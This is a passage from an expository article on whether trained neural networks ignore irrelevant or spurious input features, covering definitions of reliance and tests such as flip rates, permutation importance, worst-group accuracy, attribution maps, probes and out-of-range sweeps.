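# Whether neural networks ignore irrelevant input features, and how their reliance changes during training

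## What it means for a network to ignore a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function that learns a task from examples. Its input nearly always contains more information than the task needs. A photograph of a cat also shows the light, the background and any frame around the picture, and a film review names actors as well as giving an opinion. Such properties of the input are called features. Researchers have long studied whether a trained network's answers depend on features that should not matter.

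A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might be trained only on photographs with grey borders, which have no bearing on which animal is pictured. Suppose it correctly labels 99 in 100 new photographs that also have grey borders. If the borders of those same photographs are then repainted red, the network may do as well as before or it may label every animal a dog, and its accuracy with grey borders is compatible with either result.

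### Networks, training and data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe the usual set-up, supervised learning, as finding a function $f_\theta$ whose output approximates a target $y$, given pairs of inputs and correct answers. (For a classifier the correct answer is a label such as "cat".) The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. A network arranges its weights in layers, and Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, write the plain version as

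$$f_\theta(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1} \cdots \sigma(W_1 x)).$$

The first layer, $W_1$, takes weighted sums of the inputs. Each neuron applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to one of these sums, usually after adding a constant, to get its activation. The next layer takes weighted sums of those activations, and so on up to the output. The most familiar choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore on for some inputs and off, with an activation of zero, for others.

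Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, for instance by the average squared difference. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In practice, each step uses only a mini-batch, a small random portion of the training data. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so a series of checkpoints records how the network's function changed.

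Engineers normally test the finished network on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, called in-distribution examples. Examples from a source that differs in some way, like the red-bordered photographs, are out-of-distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard test as a guarantee about average performance on future in-distribution data. That guarantee does not cover the red-bordered photographs.

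### Constant, uninformative and spurious features

A core feature determines the correct answer wherever people use the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of fur in images of otters, since the fur is part of the object. An irrelevant feature is a property of the input that the correct answer does not depend on. How much we can infer from a low training error about the network's response to an irrelevant feature depends on how that feature was distributed in the training data.

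A *constant feature* takes a single value throughout the training data, like the grey border. The corner pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are a real case that Beneventano and colleagues mention: they have the same value in every image. Low training error puts no constraint at all on what the network does at any other value. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, make this explicit for inputs that are strings of bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. They freeze bit $k$ at $+1$ during training and release it at test time. If $g$ is any function that fits the training data, then so does

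$$f(x) = \frac{1+x_k}{2}\,g(x) + \frac{1-x_k}{2}\,r(x),$$

whatever $r$ may be. As long as $x_k = 1$ the second term vanishes, so $r$ never enters the loss. As soon as $x_k = -1$ the first term vanishes, and the output is $r$ alone.

In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the bit frozen during training affects the true answer. In their four-bit example, the function they expect training to produce ignores that bit and is wrong on half of the inputs where it takes its unseen value. The training data therefore cannot show that a constant feature is irrelevant, so someone who understands the task has to judge that.

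An *uninformative feature* varies in training but is statistically independent of the label. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each training photograph gets a grey or a red border. Here the loss does constrain the network. Write $z$ for the border colour and $x$ for the rest of the picture, and let $z$ be independent of both the animal and $x$. With squared loss, the expected loss splits in two:

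$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,z)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f(x)-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_z f(x,z)\big],$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the network's output averaged over border colours. The last term is zero only if the output stays put when the border changes, so any dependence on the border makes the expected loss worse.

This protection covers only the training range, the set of values that the feature takes in the training data, so the network's response to a green border is as unconstrained as its response to a red one was before. The protection also holds only for an average over unlimited data. In a finite training set, each photograph usually appears with just one border, and a network can lower its training loss by using the border to help memorise individual photographs.

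A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. For example, border colour is spurious if 95% of the cats in the training data have red borders and 95% of the dogs have grey ones. D'Amour and colleagues describe a medical case from Winkler and co-authors (2019), in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions depended strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, a network must use them to reach the lowest possible in-distribution error, and low training error is a reason to suspect that the network depends on them.

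In other cases the core features are sufficient. A network could reach the same low loss by using the animal's shape, the border or a mix of both. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified because it can return many functions that perform equally well on held-out data but differently on other data. They found that networks whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, could end up using different shortcuts.

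Whether a predictive feature counts as spurious depends partly on what the model is for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review. If changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction, the model is probably responding to genre, and the paper leaves the analyst to decide whether that is acceptable in a given application. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses the word more narrowly, only for correlated features that a classifier has actually picked up. It calls such a feature harmful when it can trigger the class with no object of that class in the image, as when a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". The definition above describes only the data, not whether a given network uses the feature.

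### Three senses of "ignoring"

In the plainest sense, a network ignores a feature if *its output does not change when the feature changes*. For a feature that is a single input number, Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, define this exactly as the output staying the same when that number is replaced by any other real number, in any input. Many features involve more than one number, such as a border that covers hundreds of pixels or a film's genre, which is spread over a whole review. For these, Veitch and colleagues define $X(z)$ as the input that would have arisen had the feature been $z$, all else equal, and require the network $f$ to satisfy $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$.

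Another sense concerns the weights: *the first-layer weights on the feature are all zero*. This implies the first sense, since nothing about the feature gets into the network. It makes sense only for features with input positions of their own, such as border pixels (a film's genre has no weights to inspect). And the implication does not run backwards, as a network with two neurons is enough to show. Let $x$ be a core feature and $z$ an irrelevant one, both between $-1$ and $1$ in training, and let the correct answer be $x$. Consider

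$$f(x,z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+z+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-z+2) - 2.$$

Both neurons have a non-zero weight on $z$. Throughout the training range both are on, so the $+z$ and the $-z$ cancel in the output layer and $f(x,z) = x$ exactly. Changing $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ therefore has no effect on the output, although anyone who inspected the first layer would conclude that the network uses $z$. At $z = 5$, the right-hand neuron switches off and the $z$ terms no longer cancel, so the output at $x = 0$ is $1.5$ instead of the correct $0$.

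Cancellation of this kind needs spare neurons. In the example, a single neuron could compute the same function, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - 2$. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, studied networks with one hidden layer that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. They show that if no smaller network computes the same function, a network that ignores an input must have zero weights on it. Practical networks usually have far more neurons than they need, so the result offers little assurance about them. Even without cancellation, a network can ignore an input that has nonzero weights. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Beneventano and colleagues show that training can end in this state, with the later layers discarding a neuron that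 still has nonzero first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs.

In the remaining sense, a network ignores a feature if nobody can read the feature off its activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. The two-neuron network fails this test because the difference between its two activations is exactly $2z$ within the training range. Real networks fail it too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense was constant. They then trained a probe to recover tense from the models' activations on sentences of mixed tense. For one model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% when the same model was trained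 on an equal amount of ordinary data.

Much of that information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, so it was uninformative, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

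A feature can be readable from a network's activations even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour while the other two properties varied independently of the label. In one network, colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer before training. After training, the irrelevant properties were harder to read but remained above chance. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a feature. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts how Elazar and co-authors (2021) tested the link directly by removing a property from the activations and measuring the effect on behaviour. They concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

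What happens to a user of the model depends on its output, so the first sense is the one to measure.

### Reliance

Exact indifference is rare, and a measure of degree is more useful. The reliance of a network on feature $j$ is the expected change in its output when someone sets that feature to another value $v$ and keeps the rest of the input fixed:

$$R_j(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big|f(x_{j \leftarrow v}) - f(x)\big|\Big].$$

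Here $x_{j \leftarrow v}$ is the input $x$ with feature $j$ set to $v$, and the average is over inputs $x$. If inputs and outputs are bits coded as 0 and 1, and $v$ is always the opposite of the feature's current value, this measure is the probability that flipping feature $j$ changes the output. Abbe and colleagues use this probability under its mathematical name, Boolean influence.

Reliance depends on which values one compares. In the two-neuron network, $R_z(v)$ is zero for every $v$ between $-1$ and $1$, but for $v = 5$ it is 1.5 if $x$ averages zero. The statement "the network does not rely on $z$" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the values. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) uses a related measure, the average causal effect, which is the mean output with the feature set to one value, minus a baseline. This measure also requires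 choosing what to compare with, and the default baseline is the mean output over all values in the feature's range. The average causal effect keeps the sign of the change, which shows the direction but can hide reliance. If a red border raises the "cat" score for half the photographs and lowers it equally for the other half, the signed average is zero. The absolute value in the formula above prevents this cancellation.

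A different tradition measures the change in *loss*. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the expected loss after scrambling a feature across examples, divided by the loss before. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. This suits the question of how much a feature contributes to accuracy, and they show that equally accurate models can differ widely on it. For a constant feature, however, scrambling grey borders among grey-bordered photographs changes nothing, and the ratio is 1 for every network. Changing the feature to a chosen value and watching the output avoids that problem and needs no labels. (How to estimate reliance from real data is a separate matter.)

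A model can be right to rely heavily on an irrelevant feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. In the simplest version of their argument, the measured input is $x_1 = y - x_2$, with $x_2$ independent of the target $y$. The best model computes $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $y$. Its output moves one for one with $x_2$ when $x_1$ is fixed, although $x_2$ alone does not help predict $y$. The loss cannot be split as it was earlier, because $x_2$ is not independent of $x_1$.

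Reliance as defined here is a feature's direct effect, because the other inputs are kept fixed. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) separates this from the indirect effect, which passes through other inputs that the feature influences. In this case, raising $x_2$ by one has a direct effect of $+1$ on the output, but the accompanying fall in $x_1$ contributes $-1$, so the total effect is zero. In the cat and dog photographs, repainting the border changes no other pixels, so the direct and total effects are equal and the network has nothing to correct. Lighting is a harder case because it changes how the animal itself appears, and Haufe and colleagues list it among the features that a good image classifier may have to take into account.

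## Testing reliance within the range seen in training

Anyone who can edit a feature cleanly can measure reliance directly from its definition. Other tests are useful when editing is difficult or when nobody yet suspects a particular feature. All the tests in this section use feature values that occur in the training data, so they cannot detect reliance that appears only at other values.

### Paired inputs and flip rate

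Take a set of test photographs and copy each one with only the irrelevant feature changed, for instance the same cat with a red border instead of a grey one. Then run both versions through the network. The flip rate is the share of photographs whose predicted class changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i') \neq \hat y(x_i)\big],$$

where $x_i'$ is the edited copy of $x_i$, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two predictions differ. The flip rate catches changes that a comparison of accuracies would miss. If new borders correct ten mistakes and cause ten others, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate counts all twenty.

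Researchers who plant a feature often count prediction flips in only one direction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of one class. They then added the tag to test images that the trained network had not assigned to that class, and measured the percentage that switched to it. They treated the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% did.

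A flip rate counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a red border that raises the probability of "cat" from 0.55 to 0.95. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used a more sensitive score. They counted the test images for which a planted pattern raised the probability of the target class by more than one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten digits. By this measure, networks could learn to associate a random noise pattern with a class from as few as one to three training images in datasets of 50,000 or more.

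An edit may also change more than the feature. A pasted tag covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges, and a network might react to either. Testing the same edit on a network that never saw the correlation controls for this. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". It scored 98.0% on a marked test set and 63.0% on a clean one. An ordinary network, which had not learned the shortcut, scored 83.5% on the marked set and 86.5% on the clean one, so the squares had only a small effect on it.

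### Permuting a feature

In a table of measurements, it is often unclear which replacement value to try. Leo Breiman's permutation importance, introduced in 2001, takes replacements from other rows. An analyst shuffles one column, leaves the others alone and records how much the loss rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

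where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is example $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$. The model reliance of Fisher and colleagues uses the same shuffling but divides the two losses instead of subtracting them. Both measures are cheap and work for any kind of model.

Hooker and Mentch object to permutation importance because shuffling a feature can create unrealistic inputs. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. Each value is inside its training range, but no real examples are near the combination, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. They showed the effect with ten simulated features whose true coefficients they knew. Five features, including $x_1$ and $x_2$, had a coefficient of 1. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with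 a coefficient of 1.2. This happened with both neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. The ranking was correct when the features were independent.

In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data where the answer was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but again strongly correlated with $x_1$. The networks' predictions varied much more where one feature was high and the other low, since almost no training points lay there. Shuffling moves many examples into those regions. The resulting score for $x_2$ correctly reflects that the output changes with $x_2$ there, but it is a poor guide to what the network does with the inputs it normally receives.

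The usual solution is to draw the new value from the feature's distribution *given the other features*, which avoids impossible combinations such as pregnant men, but this is difficult to do well. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, transform every feature to follow a normal distribution, predict one feature from the rest, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert back. In a linear regression with interaction terms that predicts house values in Boston, this reduced the importance of one zoning variable from about 220 under ordinary shuffling to 0.72. For comparison, always predicting the average value would give a mean squared error of about 84. A different restricted method gave the same variable a score of 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on how the analyst models the relations between features.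 For a neural network on the same data, ordinary and restricted shuffling agreed on which features were most important, though ordinary shuffling gave one of them about four times its restricted score.

Hooker and Mentch also suggest retraining the model without the feature and measuring how much worse it does. This doesn't measure the original network's reliance, because the retrained network may switch to another feature and do just as well, even if the original relied entirely on the one removed. Fisher and colleagues distinguish "algorithm reliance", which retraining measures, from the reliance of a given model.

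Conditional resampling has a further weakness, which is serious for spurious features. Take the earlier example of a spurious border, red on 95% of cats and grey on 95% of dogs, with equal numbers of each animal. A network looks only at the border and answers "cat" whenever it is red. Three ways of changing the border give the following results:

| Change to the border | Predictions that change | Error rate afterwards |
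|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| Swap red and grey | 100% | 95% |
| Shuffle across all photographs | 50% | 50% |
| Redraw, given the animal | 9.5% | 5% |

In the last row, 95% of cats again get red borders and 95% of dogs get grey ones. The error rate does not change, so the test assigns zero importance to the border, the only feature the network uses. Redrawing the borders this way cannot change any network's expected loss, because it preserves the joint distribution of animals and borders, and the animal still determines the label. Counting changed predictions instead of errors does reveal some reliance, but only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of predictions change, because that is how often the old and new borders differ.

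Ordinary shuffling is the better test in this case because the training data contains some cats with a grey border, though they are uncommon. The objection to shuffling is strongest where features constrain one another, as sex and pregnancy do.

### Accuracy by group

If each test image is labeled with its value for the irrelevant feature, a tester can compare existing images without editing any. The tester groups the images by their combination of correct answer and feature value, then computes the accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy.

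The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study reliance on backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Using a photograph collection that supplies the exact outline of each bird, they cut out each bird and pasted it onto water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each type of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure.

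*ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each group. The table below adds the accuracy of two imaginary models. One uses only the background, and the other always predicts "landbird".

| Group | Training images | Background only | Always "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 0% |
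| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | 4,795 | 95.0% | 76.8% |
| **Worst group** | | 0% | 0% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do. For the background-only model, the weighted average is $(3{,}498 + 1{,}057)/4{,}795 = 95.0\%$, while a plain average over the balanced test images would be 50%. A standard image network that they trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, only 2.3 percentage points above the background-only model. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, even though it classified every training image correctly.

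Comparing a model's accuracy on the same type of bird on land and on water is a better test of whether it relies on the background than low worst-group accuracy alone. A model that always answers "landbird" has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though its answers never change when someone swaps the backgrounds.

Even that comparison can be misleading, because the groups contain different images that may differ in other ways. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing training methods, by about 34.7% for one of them. A single worst-group figure can therefore reflect both reliance on the background and the difficulty of particular species.

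In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause with laughter and birdsong with wind. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the companion sound always accompanied the target, and a control classifier on clips without the companion sound. They tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip, using a score that gives equal weight to target and non-target clips.

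The birdsong classifier trained with wind scored 0.889 on windy clips and 0.713 on clips without wind. Bolaños and colleagues judged from such drops that four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The exception was the dog classifier, whose companion sound was a clock. But the control classifier, trained without wind, also did better on the windy clips, scoring 0.845 against 0.762. Nearly half of the birdsong drop may therefore be due to the windy clips being easier. For applause, the control did worse on clips with laughter, so the drop of 0.075 probably understates the classifier's reliance on laughter. These corrections are rough, because each score has an uncertainty of roughly 0.04 to 0.08.

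### Gradients and attribution maps

All the methods above require the tester to already suspect a particular feature. An attribution map could in principle suggest one, because it scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The simplest kind, the saliency map, uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class changes as each pixel changes slightly. Another common kind, Grad-CAM, pools gradients over whole channels of the network's internal image features, which gives a smoother map.

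A gradient is the slope at one point, so it can be tiny even when a large change in the input would have a large effect on the output. Suppose a border is coded as $z = 0$ or $z = 1$ and the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-20(z - 1/2)})$. Changing $z$ from 0 to 1 raises this probability from below 0.0001 to above 0.9999, yet the slope at both values is less than 0.001. Hooker and Mentch likewise note that saliency will be low if the output changes sharply only at values far from any observed example.

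Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps on networks they knew relied on a planted feature. The images were two kinds of X-ray and a set of dog photographs, and the planted features were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted feature, using a similarity score where 1 means identical.

In the task of judging bone age from hand X-rays, four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on images with the tag when the networks relied on it, but they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when the networks did not. In the dog task, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). Maps can evidently highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on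 blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw attribution maps, and others saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept. Participants who were not warned about spurious features did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was less pessimistic, concluding that some explanations may reveal spurious features nobody knew about in advance.

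Some later results are more favourable. In the textbook's white-square example, the map's brightest point fell on the square in 96% of marked images for saliency and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, Grad-CAM still pointed to the corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for saliency. The planted square is an easy case because it is always in the same place, and whoever scored the maps knew which corner to check.

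Single maps are noisy, so several recent methods combine many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by meaningful image regions and reports detecting shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and applies a statistical test to the rankings of different models. But *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining maps over a whole dataset assumes that the shortcut sits in a similar place in every image. Its method first groups maps with similar patterns, then masks the highlighted regions or suppresses the matching internal features to see whether performance changes.

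Maps can also highlight pixels in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added the same patch to test images of ships. The more common the patch was in training, the more often networks labelled these ships "dog". For each mistake, the method finds the most harmful training image and maps which of its pixels contributed most to the mistake. As the patch became more common, a larger share of these pixels fell inside it.

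Bolaños and colleagues used language models to describe in words what the classifiers relied on. They silenced short segments of each recording to find the parts that most affected the classifier's output. Six audio-language models described those parts, and a language model extracted recurring concepts from the descriptions. They kept concepts that at least three of the six models agreed on. For three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, these concepts included the companion sound, such as "laughter" for applause. For birdsong with wind, the only concept was "continuous sound".

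The method raised no false alarms for the dog classifier or the five controls, which is encouraging, but six cases are few, and the researchers knew which companion sound to look for when they scored the results. The lists also contained mistakes, such as "explosion" for one applause classifier and "sneezing" for a dog classifier. Someone without prior knowledge would have to check every listed concept, for instance by adding or removing the sound and measuring the flip rate, so attribution is best used to suggest candidates for such tests.

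### Probes and use

A high probe score is weak evidence of use, because networks that encode a feature equally well can rely on it to very different degrees. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They then trained probes to estimate the patient's age from the activations, and compared networks whose probes had about the same error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The performance of networks trained on age-balanced data differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age, compared with 47% for networks trained on data with a strengthened link between age and disease.

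A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network ignores a feature. A feature absent from a layer's activations cannot affect the output through that layer, but a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection methods on the activations of chest X-ray models. Linear probes easily detected patients' sex but missed their race, which several other methods flagged.

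However, the evidence that the models encoded race is modest. Three of the 13 methods reported a difference on every dataset, including artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10, only 3 or 4 flagged race in one hospital dataset and 2 in the other.

### The shortcut test for features that nobody can edit

Nobody can repaint a patient's age in an X-ray. Age also affects the risk of many diseases, so some dependence on it may be legitimate. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Instead of editing the image, their shortcut test varies how strongly the network encodes the attribute:

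1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, on top of shared layers.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes them encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five random seeds each, giving 125 networks.
3. Freeze the shared layers of each network and train a probe to predict age. A larger error means weaker encoding.
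4. Measure how much each network's rates of true and false positives vary with patient age, and correlate this unfairness with the probe error across all the networks.

If the networks use age as a shortcut, encoding age more weakly should make them fairer, so the correlation between age encoding and fairness should be negative. In the original X-ray data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than the others, and the correlation was weak (−0.22) but statistically significant. When Brown and colleagues dropped selected patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. In a balanced version of the data, it was 0.12 and not significant. The test result therefore changed as it should with the known strength of the shortcut.

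Their skin-disease example shows what the test adds to simpler checks. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. These facts suggest a shortcut, but the correlation was not significant. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the unfairness, which can also arise when, for example, a condition looks different in different groups. However, the correlation for acne (−0.18, p = 0.07) was close to the one for effusion (−0.22, p = 0.02), so the two cases differ less than the conclusions suggest.

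The test requires age labels and many training runs, and it is unreliable if the chosen factors do not produce networks that differ widely in how strongly they encode age. It indicates whether a training set-up contains a shortcut but does not measure the shortcut's strength, and it examines a family of retrained networks instead of the one already in use. Forcing age out of the shared layers may also remove signs of disease that vary with age. In the original X-ray data, the networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but worse at detecting effusion.

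## Testing by moving the feature outside its training range

A range-shift test sets one feature to values outside its training range and measures how the output changes. If the feature was constant in training, this is the only way to measure the network's reliance on it, because its training range contains only one value. The test can also reveal reliance on a varying feature that in-range tests miss, because the output may not change with the feature until it leaves the training range.

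### Running the test

A tester who can edit the feature cleanly can proceed as follows:

1. Take a sample of ordinary test inputs, and find the lowest and highest values that the feature takes in the training data.
2. In each input, move the feature in small steps from inside this range to well outside it, in both directions. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Plot the output against the feature's value, with one curve for each input. At each value $v$, also compute the reliance $R_j(v)$, the average size of the change from the original output.
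4. Repeat the sweep on several untrained copies of the network with random weights. Then repeat it on the trained network with a core feature in place of the irrelevant one.

The two-neuron network from the first section should output $x$, and the irrelevant feature $z$ stayed between $-1$ and $1$ in training. The table gives the network's output as we sweep $z$ from three starting inputs.

| | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=2$ | $z=5$ | $z=10$ |
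|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| $x=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| $x=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Average change | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 4 |

Inside the training range, the output is always correct. Outside it, the curve bends at $z=1$ in the top row, $z=2$ in the middle row and $z=3$ in the bottom row. A test that started only from $x=1$ and stopped at $z=2$ would find no errors, so the test needs a variety of inputs and a wide range of $z$.

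Plotting a classifier's raw scores as well as its probabilities is useful because most classifiers convert scores to probabilities with softmax, a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. If the probability of "cat" is already 0.999, a large rise in the raw score for "cat" barely changes the probability.

The untrained copies show how much the output moves without any learning. A flat curve alone does not prove that training taught the network to ignore the feature. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks trained or designed for invariance, meaning that their outputs change less when the input is transformed. If the curve is not flat and the trained network's slope resembles the slopes of its untrained copies, the slope may come from the random starting weights, which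 training on a constant feature can leave in place.

A network may stop responding to any feature once its input is strange enough, so the test also sweeps a core feature. If the output does not change when the core feature varies either, a flat curve for the irrelevant feature is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

### Why in-range tests can miss the problem

Because the two-neuron network matches $f(x,z)=x$ exactly within the training range, the two functions have the same accuracy, flip rate, permutation importance and gradients there. The first-layer weights or a probe would show that $z$ enters the network, but not that it starts to affect the output at larger values.

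More in-range data does not always help. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two candidate functions, one of which produced the data. The functions differ by $\varepsilon$ on average within the training range (measured as a root mean square), and each of the $n$ training labels includes random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Whatever procedure an analyst uses to choose between the functions from this data, for at least one of them the probability of a correct choice is no higher than

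$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound covers cross-validation and held-out loss as special cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 examples it is about 0.69, and with 10,000 examples it is nearly 1, so more data can help if the functions differ slightly inside the range. If they agree exactly there, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is one half, the same as tossing a coin, however much data the analyst collects.

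Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network to compute $\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its average error, as a percentage of the average size of the correct answer, was 0.3% inside that range and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When they gave a network of the same design $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs never leave their training range, because they repeat every $2\pi$. Since $x$ is a core feature here, the example is about extrapolation in general.

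### Linear extrapolation in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, it is possible to work out what the far end of a sweep looks like. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and move feature $j$ by an amount $s$. The weighted sum that enters neuron $i$ changes by $s\,w_{ij}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the neuron's weight on the feature. If $s$ is large and positive, every neuron with a positive weight on the feature is on and every neuron with a negative weight is off. The reverse holds if $s$ is large and negative. The slope of the output therefore settles at one of two values:

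$$\text{far right: } \sum_{i:\,w_{ij}>0} a_i w_{ij}, \qquad \text{far left: } \sum_{i:\,w_{ij}<0} a_i w_{ij}.$$

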